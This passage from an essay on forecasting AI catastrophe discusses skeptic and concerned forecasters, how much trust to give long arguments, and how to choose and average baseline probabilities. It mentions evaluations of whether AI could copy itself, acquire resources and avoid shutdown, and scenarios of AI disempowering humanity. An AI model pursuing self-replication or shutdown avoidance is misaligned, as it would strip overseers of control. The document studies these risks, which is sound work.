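The groups also made different outcomes the default. A concerned participant, whom the study calls Teshi, observed that skeptics list the events that extinction requires and multiply their probabilities, while the concerned group does the same for survival. Multiplying this way makes either outcome look unlikely, and Lifland had the same complaint about how Carlsmith set up his argument.

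The skeptics did not dismiss every step. One of them, Gus, put the chance that a sentient AI would seek human extinction at 15%, and thought a few other skeptics would find that high. But he considered even a 1% overall risk high, so he must have mostly doubted other steps, such as whether such an AI would exist by 2100.

Both groups thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, with median probabilities of 90% among the skeptics and 88% among the concerned. But they differed widely when the Institute asked what year AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median skeptic said 2450 and the median concerned participant said 2045. Skeptics expected some important tasks to keep needing humans, and expected AI to acquire physical abilities more slowly than mental ones.

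The Institute also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes from AI, including extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and average well-being falling below 4 out of 10. The table gives the median probability of at least one of them. Medians for separate periods do not have to add up to the median for the whole period.

| Period | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
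| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Any time before 3023 | 30% | 40% |

The groups nearly agree about the risk over a thousand years. The skeptics think the world changes slowly, so they expect trouble later and are far from confident that it will never come. One of them, James, said his view would be substantially different for the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century. A baseline of 0.1% for risk by 2100 therefore can't be reused for AI risk in general.

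The estimates also depended on the outcome being forecast. The skeptics' median for these bad outcomes before 2100 was about 60 times their final median for existential catastrophe. They thought killing everyone would be very hard, even for an AI that had killed a great many people. On the Forecasting Research Institute's forum summary of the study, a reader who otherwise shared the concerned group's estimates objected to the focus on extinction. This reader thought extinction was perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes in general.

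### What the forecasts imply about trust

The other big difference was how the groups treated long arguments. The concerned participants were more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, while the skeptics doubted that such arguments help forecast the future. Blake, a skeptic, said that reality usually overwhelms theory unless the theory is well grounded in something like mathematics.

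The discounting formula can be rearranged to find the trust that a forecast implies:

t = (p − b)/(a − b)

Suppose the argument implies a 90% chance of catastrophe and everyone has a baseline of 0.1% (both figures are invented). Someone who ends at 0.12%, like the median skeptic, then gives the argument about a 0.02% chance of being sound, or 1 in 4,500. Someone who ends at 20%, like the median concerned participant, gives it about a 22% chance. This thousandfold difference in trust in the argument would explain the entire disagreement.

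But the concerned participant may have a higher baseline. If it is 15%, she needs to give the argument only about 7% trust to reach 20%. Her forecast is the same in both cases, but different arguments would change her mind. If she adopted the skeptic's 0.1% baseline and kept her 7% trust, her forecast would fall to about 6%. If her baseline was 0.1% all along, she and the skeptic already agree on it, so they should discuss whether the argument is good instead of debating reference classes.

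The median skeptic has much less choice of baseline, since a final credence of 0.12% requires both a very low baseline and very little trust in an argument that gives 90%. The skeptic might, however, deny that the argument gives anything like 90%. Skeptics objected to chain arguments because a long series of specific events is unlikely to happen, which is a reason to lower the argument's figure, and because theory is a poor guide to the future, which is a reason to lower trust in the argument. Someone who puts her own probabilities on the steps and gets 0.12% can trust her calculation completely.

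The forecasts alone therefore can't separate the effect of the baseline from the effect of trust in long arguments. For other evidence about trust, the Institute asked participants how their forecasts for 2100 would change if certain things happened by 2030. A theoretical solution to the alignment problem that most people who had thought about it carefully agreed should work would lower the median concerned participant's forecast from 25% to 2%, but it would not change the median skeptic's. A fall in corporate investment in AI to a quarter of its 2021 level would halve the median skeptic's forecast, to 0.05%. So the skeptics could still become less worried, but not because of a theoretical solution. That at least fits a general distrust of long arguments, whether they conclude that the risk is high or low.

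Each group also trusted its own kind of expert. If at least three of five prominent alignment researchers halved their estimates of the risk, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop to 6% and the median skeptic's would not change. If the median superforecaster from the tournament raised their estimate of AI extinction risk to 5% or more, the median skeptic's estimate would rise to 1%. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants would take a change of mind by people whose reasoning they respect as a sign that important new evidence had appeared, rather than merely deferring to them.

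None of the 37 questions of this kind covered what participants would believe if they decided that every multi-step argument about AI was worthless. Answers to such a question would have revealed their baselines directly.

### The question most likely to narrow the gap

The Institute hoped to find cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would change people's forecasts for 2100. The strongest one for reducing disagreement concerned METR (then called ARC Evals), which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. The question was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that the most advanced AI could make effective plans to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down "in the wild". The median skeptic gave this a 1% chance, and the median concerned participant gave it 25%.

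For 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant, one of two nearly identical versions of this question was the best at reducing disagreement, but the expected reduction was only about 5%. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with Blake, who put the risk of catastrophe at 0.20%, and Yael, a concerned participant who put it at 22.9%.

| Evaluators' conclusion by 2030 | Blake | Yael | Gap in percentage points |
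|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet known | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| AI has all three abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| No such finding | 0.20% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake gave a positive finding a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%. The researchers combined these into about 22%. Weighting the two possible gaps by that figure gives an expected gap of about 21.7 points. Rosenberg and colleagues, who measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale, report 21.5, about 5% less than at the start.

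All the expected narrowing comes from the case where evaluators find nothing and Yael becomes less worried. If they find the three abilities, she moves further from Blake. The median skeptic would respond more than Blake, rising from 0.1% to 1%. With the same invented argument and baseline as before, this tenfold increase would raise the skeptic's trust to only about 1%.

The 5% is low partly for a mathematical reason. A person's forecast must equal the average of the forecasts she expects to have later, so a skeptic at 0.1% can see at most a 10% chance of rising to 1% or more. Some participants also thought a positive finding would be hard to interpret. James pointed out that AI might barely have the three abilities, and that the news would lead people to strengthen their safeguards. Some concerned participants would become more worried because dangerous AI would be arriving sooner, while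 others would be reassured that evaluators had caught it in time.

These conditional forecasts are also rough. The Institute asked twice how likely existential catastrophe would be if AI caused two disasters of increasing size by 2030. The concerned group's median forecast was 37% when participants spent about ten minutes on the question. It fell to 17% when they spent about an hour, which was lower than the 25% they had started with.

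In late 2026 the METR question still has four years to run. AI systems have become much better at working without supervision since the spring of 2023, so the median skeptic's 1% now looks too low. But a positive answer requires evaluators to find all three abilities in real conditions or in tests that closely resemble them. Escaping a test environment would not show that an AI agent could obtain the resources it needed or keep people from shutting it down. Progress towards a positive answer should make skeptics more worried, by their own forecasts, but it may not bring the two groups closer together.

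### How well the forecasters predicted AI progress

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the Forecasting Research Institute compared those answers with the 2022 forecasts. Superforecasters and experts had both underestimated AI. The median superforecaster had expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median expert in 2030. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

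The table shows how much probability each group had given to what actually happened on four measures of AI progress.

| Measure | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts gave each of the four outcomes between two and four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. If the outcomes were independent, together they would favour the experts' view of AI progress by a likelihood ratio of about 65. But they are far from independent, because faster improvement in language models could explain all four, so a fair ratio is much lower.

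In an earlier set of contests with a similar result, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of AI benchmark scores between 2021 and 2023. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress. By the second year the machine learning researchers were better calibrated, but the superforecasters' predictions were still too low.

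This record counts against assuming that AI changes slowly, but assuming slow change did well on other subjects. In the tournament, individual forecasters did no better than simple rules that predicted no change or extended the current trend. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters on both subjects, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on green technology. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

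### From 2025 to 2100

The Forecasting Research Institute found that the correlations between tournament participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. This is limited evidence, because few questions had answers yet, but it means that nobody can defend a baseline of 0.1% or 20% by pointing to the tournament's best forecasters.

Another problem is that nobody has a track record of forecasting almost eighty years ahead. In one large comparison of superforecasters with other people, the average question stayed open for 214 days. Rosenberg and colleagues mention research in which experts predicted some political trends over 25 years better than simple base rates did, but much less accurately than they did over two years.

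Being ten years off about when AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad also matters less for forecasts about 2100 than it might seem. The skeptics in the 2023 study already expected AI to surpass people at most cognitive work by then, so faster progress does not contradict their view of the century. To raise their estimates of catastrophe, they would need a reason to think such systems would be dangerous or hard to control, and a gold medal in mathematics is little evidence of either.

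The mistake does weaken one of their reasons for a low baseline. They expected several centuries to pass between AI that outperforms people at most cognitive tasks and AI that displaces humans, and they put much of the danger after 2100. If their dates are too late in general, some of that danger belongs in this century. Suppose a skeptic thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will displace humans by 2100, and a 1% chance of existential catastrophe if it does. That contributes 0.1% to her forecast. If she sees faster progress and raises the 10% to 50%, the contribution rises fivefold to 0.5%, which is still far below 20%.

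More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters put the probability at 1% and the experts at 9%. The Institute has also announced a panel of experts who will forecast AI progress repeatedly. If the same people answer for several years, their answers may show whether those who underestimated AI also raise their estimates of the danger or only predict earlier dates.

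## Tests for a fair baseline

A reader who rejects a long argument in favor of a baseline has usually replaced it with another argument. "No technology has ever ended humanity, so AI probably won't" and "capable species have often displaced less capable ones, so AI may displace us" are both arguments. If she distrusted the long argument because it might contain a flaw, she should check the short one for flaws too.

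Econlib (2005) describes the same regress for people who use Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities when new evidence arrives. Every prior except the first can come from the previous round of evidence, and if the first is wrong, everything built on it may be wrong too. The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid answered that we should start from common sense.

Robin Hanson has suggested asking where a prior came from and treating the answer as evidence. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*, a forum post, describes his idea as interesting but not clearly right. A superforecaster who trained on political questions, where little usually changes, might ask what she would have thought after ten years among AI safety researchers. This could make her less sure of her baseline, but she would need another belief about AI to decide which background is the better guide to it.

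The argument for a baseline may itself need discounting, which requires another baseline, but this regress is less serious than it seems. Suppose a reader gives 30% trust to Carlsmith's 5% and has a baseline of 0.1% (only Carlsmith's figure is real). Her overall credence is about 1.6%. She then admits that she has only 60% trust in the argument for 0.1%, and would say 10% if it failed. Her baseline rises to about 4.1% and her overall credence to about 4.3%. The 10% has a weight of 28% in her answer, and any later fallback figure will have less.

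### Whether shorter arguments are safer

Short arguments have fewer steps where a mistake could go unnoticed. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, illustrated the weakness of long ones in GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), using Hanson's argument for signing up for cryonics. Hanson had relied on ten propositions, each of which he thought 50–80% likely. If he should have given just one of them a probability of one in 100,000, or if he had overlooked a condition that unlikely, his result would be completely wrong.

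A short argument may look short only because nobody has written out its assumptions. The argument about past technologies assumes that AI belongs in the same category as them, that enough of them could have ended humanity for their record to be informative, that survivors see a fair sample of that record, and that future AI will be no more dangerous than what came before. If each assumption has a 90% chance of being true given the ones before it (a figure invented for illustration), the chance that all four are true is about 66%.

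Karnofsky finds it very hard to explain which rules of thumb he uses, how he weighs them and why he trusts them, since many come from experiences he can't easily share. Someone who lays out a chain of causes gives critics something to attack. So people find more faults in long arguments partly because they can see more of the reasoning.

A short argument deserves extra trust when people have used the same step many times and checked the results, as insurers have with smokers. Nobody has done this for the step from steam engines to AI. A reader should write out the argument for her baseline in as much detail as Carlsmith gave his before comparing the two.

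### Choosing the baseline first

A person who chooses her baseline last can reach almost any conclusion. If she puts 30% trust in Carlsmith's 5%, the argument contributes 1.5 percentage points to her estimate, and the baseline can add anywhere from 0 to 70 more. She should therefore write the baseline down before she judges the argument, much as Kaufman, before building his model, decided what probability would make him sign up for cryonics.

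She can't always settle on one baseline in advance, because doubts about whether very capable systems are coming support a lower baseline than doubts about Carlsmith's wording. She can write down a baseline for each kind of failure, with her reasons, and decide later which kind she has found.

She may also learn something new about the baseline, as one participant in the 2023 study did about past extinctions. New information like this is a good reason to change a baseline, but discomfort with the final number is not.

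### Using the same evidence twice

Proponents often use the comparison with more capable species to support both the argument and the baseline. They may cite gorillas in support of Carlsmith's fifth premise, that power-seeking AI would go on to disempower humanity, and again to justify a high baseline in case the argument fails. But if the argument fails because the comparison with gorillas is misleading, the case for a high baseline fails too.

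Suppose a proponent thinks an argument for a 90% chance of catastrophe has a 20% chance of being sound. If it is unsound, she uses a baseline of 15%, based on the species comparison. Her overall credence is 30%. She then realises that the comparison is at fault in half of the cases where the argument is unsound, and in those cases she would put the chance of catastrophe at 1%. Her baseline falls to 8% and her overall credence to about 24%. This invented example shows how she can keep using the comparison where it still holds.

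Skeptics can make the same mistake with the assumption that technology changes slowly. Someone might use it to lower the probability of Carlsmith's first premise, to justify distrusting the whole argument, and to support a baseline of 0.1%. If AI turns out to develop quickly, all three reasons for a low estimate fail together, even though they seemed independent.

### Discounting arguments for safety

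The same discount applies to long, untested arguments for safety. Suppose a reader's baseline is 5% and she gives such arguments 30% trust. An argument for a 90% chance of catastrophe raises her credence to 30.5%, while an argument for a 0.1% chance lowers it from 5% to only about 3.5%. If she accepts the 0.1% outright because it sounds sensible, she is applying the discount only to conclusions she dislikes.

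She can also consider both arguments together. They give different probabilities for the same event, so at most one can be right, and her trust in the two can't add up to more than 100%. If she puts 20% of her trust in each argument and the remaining 60% in her baseline, her overall credence is about 21%.

Arguments don't have to be trusted equally if they differ in a relevant way. An argument for safety whose main steps engineers have tested deserves more trust than one that relies on predictions about how governments will behave, and the same is true of arguments for danger.

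Arguments for safety that list several defences can also be weaker than they look. In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) responds to the four survival stories told by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne. He compares them with Swiss cheese models, in which an accident happens only if every layer of protection has a hole, and points out that the layers in the survival stories are related differently. He argues that, because of this, even someone who is indifferent between the possibilities should think doom more likely than she might first suppose.

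Treating defences as independent understates the chance that they all fail if one event could defeat them all. Four independent defences that each fail half the time all fail about 6% of the time. If there is also a 10% chance of something that would defeat all four, such as a race between countries that makes everyone cut corners, the chance that they all fail rises to about 16%. Grossi also distinguishes risk from uncertainty, and his doubts about estimating the probability of doom count against confident optimists as well as confident pessimists.

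### Matching the outcome

The baseline must describe the same event as the argument. More than half of the warnings on Mazur's list of health controversies were valid, but that rate is for harm of some kind, not human extinction. Mass death and extinction also need separate baselines. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' median probability for an AI catastrophe that killed at least a tenth of humanity was more than five times their median for extinction.

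Skeptics often make the opposite mistake by using the absence of extinctions as a baseline for Carlsmith's argument, which also counts a permanent AI takeover that leaves billions of people alive. The skeptics' median from the 2023 study is also unsuitable because that study defined the outcome more narrowly. The baseline has to cover the same period as Carlsmith's argument too, which ends at 2070.

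### What people mean by "the outside view"

Many people defend a low baseline by saying that they are taking the outside view. In forecasting research, this originally meant ignoring the details of a case and looking at the statistics for similar ones. Daniel Kokotajlo, later one of the people who wrote *AI 2027*, thought the phrase had come to mean far too much. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), he listed the things he had heard people call by that name:

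- predicting from a reference class
- extending a trend
- averaging the results of several methods
- correcting for a bias
- deferring to a large group, such as experts or a market
- distrusting ideas that sound weird
- appealing to a prior, which may come from nothing more than intuition

He had made a similar list for "the inside view", and one well-known model of when advanced AI will arrive appeared on both lists. He had the impression that only about a fifth of the uses of "outside view" involved a reference class. The phrase is well regarded because of evidence about reference classes, and he thought people were using its reputation to justify methods that lacked such support. Someone who corrects for a bias by intuition, for example, has to guess how far to move the estimate and may ignore biases in the other direction.

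Kokotajlo wanted people to say which of these methods they were using, though he did not want them to give up any, even the distrust of weird ideas. If a skeptic says that AI catastrophe is unlikely "on the outside view", a listener can't tell whether she has a set of past cases in mind or just finds the idea strange.

He distinguishes analogies from reference classes, and his example of an analogy is being torn between seeing AI as a technology and seeing it as a new intelligent species. An analogy can rest on a few loosely similar cases. On this view, the forecasting record of reference classes doesn't count as support for either of the main historical baselines.

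Eliezer Yudkowsky worried that people would start calling everything a reference class. Under the test he proposed, a comparison is an analogy rather than a reference class if the new case differs from the members of the class more than they differ from one another. AI systems fail this test for the class of species, whose members are all evolved living things. For the class of technologies, the result depends on whether AI differs more from a steam engine than a steam engine does from a vaccine, and the two sides would disagree about that.

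Some readers thought a permanent ban on the phrase went too far. One found it useful as a name for reasoning from patterns rather than mechanisms, without implying that either was better. Someone who keeps the phrase can still say which pattern she means.

### Using several baselines

If several baselines pass these tests, a reader may not want to choose just one. Karnofsky proposes what he calls cluster thinking, in which a person looks at a decision from several perspectives, notes the conclusion each leads to, and limits the influence of those that are very uncertain, rather than accepting whatever follows from a single model. Under this approach, an uncertain argument that animal welfare is 100,000 times as promising a cause as global poverty gets no more weight than an equally uncertain argument that it is ten times as promising.

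Karnofsky compares this with being drunk and thinking of a clever reason to jump from a height. A drunk person should not try to calculate how much to adjust for being drunk, because the calculation would be impaired too. He is better off with a firm limit on how far any such argument can move him. Karnofsky also observes that successful forecasting systems tend to combine several models and keep any one from dominating.

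Karnofsky's limit makes less difference to a probability than to a decision. Catastrophe can't be more than 100% likely, so an argument that a reader trusts 2% can add at most two percentage points to her credence. But if she multiplies those points by trillions of future lives, they can outweigh everything else she cares about. The limit prevents this. Karnofsky recommends cluster thinking for making good decisions, not for forming correct beliefs. A government using it might decide to pay for tests of dangerous AI systems, which look sensible from most perspectives, but it wouldn't get a baseline that way.

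Cluster thinking can also favour skeptics without anyone noticing. Karnofsky often pairs it with "regression to normality", which requires more solid support for stranger conclusions, so conventional opinion becomes one of the perspectives. He thought most people regressed to normality far too much. He had at first resisted other people's views about the most worrying global catastrophic risks, but later decided that they had researched the subject more thoroughly than he had realised.

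Nick Beckstead gave conventional opinion a larger role in *Common sense as a prior* (2013). He advised people to believe what they think a broad coalition of trustworthy people would believe if those people had the same evidence and were trying to be accurate. He counted people as trustworthy if they met standards that many others accept, such as success in a field that rewards good predictions. He suggested the top tenth of people with an Ivy League or equivalent education as a rough guide.

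Beckstead's method resembles Reid's answer to the regress. Everyone has blind spots, and people tend to admire others who share theirs, so a wide group is likely to make fewer mistakes than a circle of friends. Beckstead said this applied to his own community of effective altruists. He also thought losing an argument was often a poor reason to change one's mind. A brilliant creationist could defeat an ordinary student in a debate about evolution, but the student should barely change his view, because he knows other people could defend evolution much better.

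This gives a reader who can't fault Carlsmith's argument a reason to stay near the common view, but not a reason to ignore the argument. Beckstead wanted people to use both the coalition's opinions and its standards for judging new evidence, and to test unusual ideas by trying to persuade its members. In the LessWrong discussion of *Common sense as a prior*, one commenter was comfortable with elite common sense as a starting point to be updated, but not as an "eternal edict".

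Beckstead expected common sense to be less reliable where people have little reason to be accurate, including where the rewards for being right are far off. Forecasts of catastrophe by 2100 are a clear example. He also had no settled way to combine the opinions of people who disagree, and suspected that a simple average would give cranks too much influence.

### Choosing an average

A reader who wants a single number must choose how to combine her baselines, and the choice can matter a great deal. Suppose she gives equal weight to baselines of 0.1%, 5% and 50%. Their simple average is 18.4%. She could instead take the geometric mean of the odds, which are 1 to 999, 1 to 19 and 1 to 1. Multiplying them gives 1 to 18,981, and the cube root is about 1 to 26.7, or 3.6%. If she has 50% trust in Carlsmith's 5%, her overall credence is 11.7% using the simple average and 4.3% using the geometric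 mean.

The table shows what happens when she changes one baseline. All the baselines are invented.

| Baselines | Simple average | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 5%, 50% | 18.4% | 3.6% |
| 0.0001%, 5%, 50% | 18.3% | 0.4% |
| 0.1%, 5%, 90% | 31.7% | 7.2% |

The simple average is right if the baselines come from rival theories, exactly one of which is correct. If she thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the correct figure is 50%, her probability of catastrophe must be at least 16.7%, however low the other two baselines are, so she can't also say 3.6%. *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for simple averaging more generally, including when one expert says 10%, another says 1% and nobody knows which to trust. In that case the simple average is 5.5%, while the geometric mean of the odds gives about 3.2%.

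The case for the geometric mean is stronger when the numbers are the considered opinions of people who may know different things. Someone who says one in a million may have excellent information, but the simple average barely distinguishes her from someone who says one in a thousand. In 2014, Satopää and colleagues compared ways of combining about 1,300 forecasters' answers to 69 questions about world politics, and found that the geometric mean did better than simple averaging. Those questions were very different from whether AI will end humanity, though.

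Another advantage of the geometric mean of odds is that it gives the same result whether a reader averages before or after updating on new evidence. A likelihood ratio of 10 raises the three baselines to 1.0%, 34.5% and 90.9%, and the geometric mean of the odds gives 27.3% in either order. Simple averaging gives 69% if she averages first and 42% if she averages afterwards. But a defender of simple averages can reply that the weights should change as well. The evidence was most probable under the theory that gave 50%, so that theory's weight should rise from 33% to 69%. With the new weights, simple averaging gives 69% in either order.

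Technology and species baselines are mostly rival theories about what AI will become, so an arithmetic mean suits them better than a geometric mean, with each baseline weighted by the reader's credence in its theory. The geometric mean is easier to defend for combining the forecasts of skeptics and concerned participants. Neither rule is always correct. In an example from an online discussion, three players each receive one card from a jack, a queen and a king. The first two each say that the third has a 50% chance of holding the king. Both averages give 50%, but neither player would give that answer while holding the king, so the third player must have it.

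The choice of rule has already affected a published estimate of AI risk. Bates surveyed 42 people about the steps to a catastrophe from out-of-control AI and used the geometric mean of odds to get a headline figure of 1.6%. A critic who preferred the simple average put it at 9.7%. Bates's method doesn't work with answers of 0% or 100%, so he had to change them to 1% and 99%. He noted that someone who answered 99.9% therefore counted as more certain than someone who answered 100%.

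Equal weights are another choice that only looks neutral, because the average depends on how the baselines are divided. If a skeptic splits past technologies into machines and medicines, and each gives a baseline of 0.1%, the simple average falls from 18.4% to 13.8% and the geometric mean of the odds from 3.6% to 1.5%, although nobody has learned anything about AI. A reader can avoid averaging by reporting a range, here about 2.6% to 27.5% with 50% trust in Carlsmith's argument, but she then needs a further rule before she can act, as with any imprecise credence.

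### What is left to judgment

A critic could object that these tests leave the important decisions to judgment: how much to trust an argument, which theories deserve weight and how different AI is from everything before it. A skeptic with a baseline of 0.1% and a proponent with a baseline of 15% could both pass every test. Karnofsky concedes that when the important numbers are guesses, people can often reach whatever conclusion they want.

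The tests at least show whether a reader's estimate depends more on her trust in the argument or on her baseline. Suppose two readers both put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at about 2.6%. One gives Carlsmith's argument 50% trust and has a baseline of 0.1%, while the other gives it 10% trust and has a baseline of 2.3%. If someone found a fatal flaw in the argument, the first reader's estimate would drop to 0.1%, while the second's would fall only to 2.3%. The first reader should therefore spend her time on Carlsmith's critics, and the second on the history behind her baseline.
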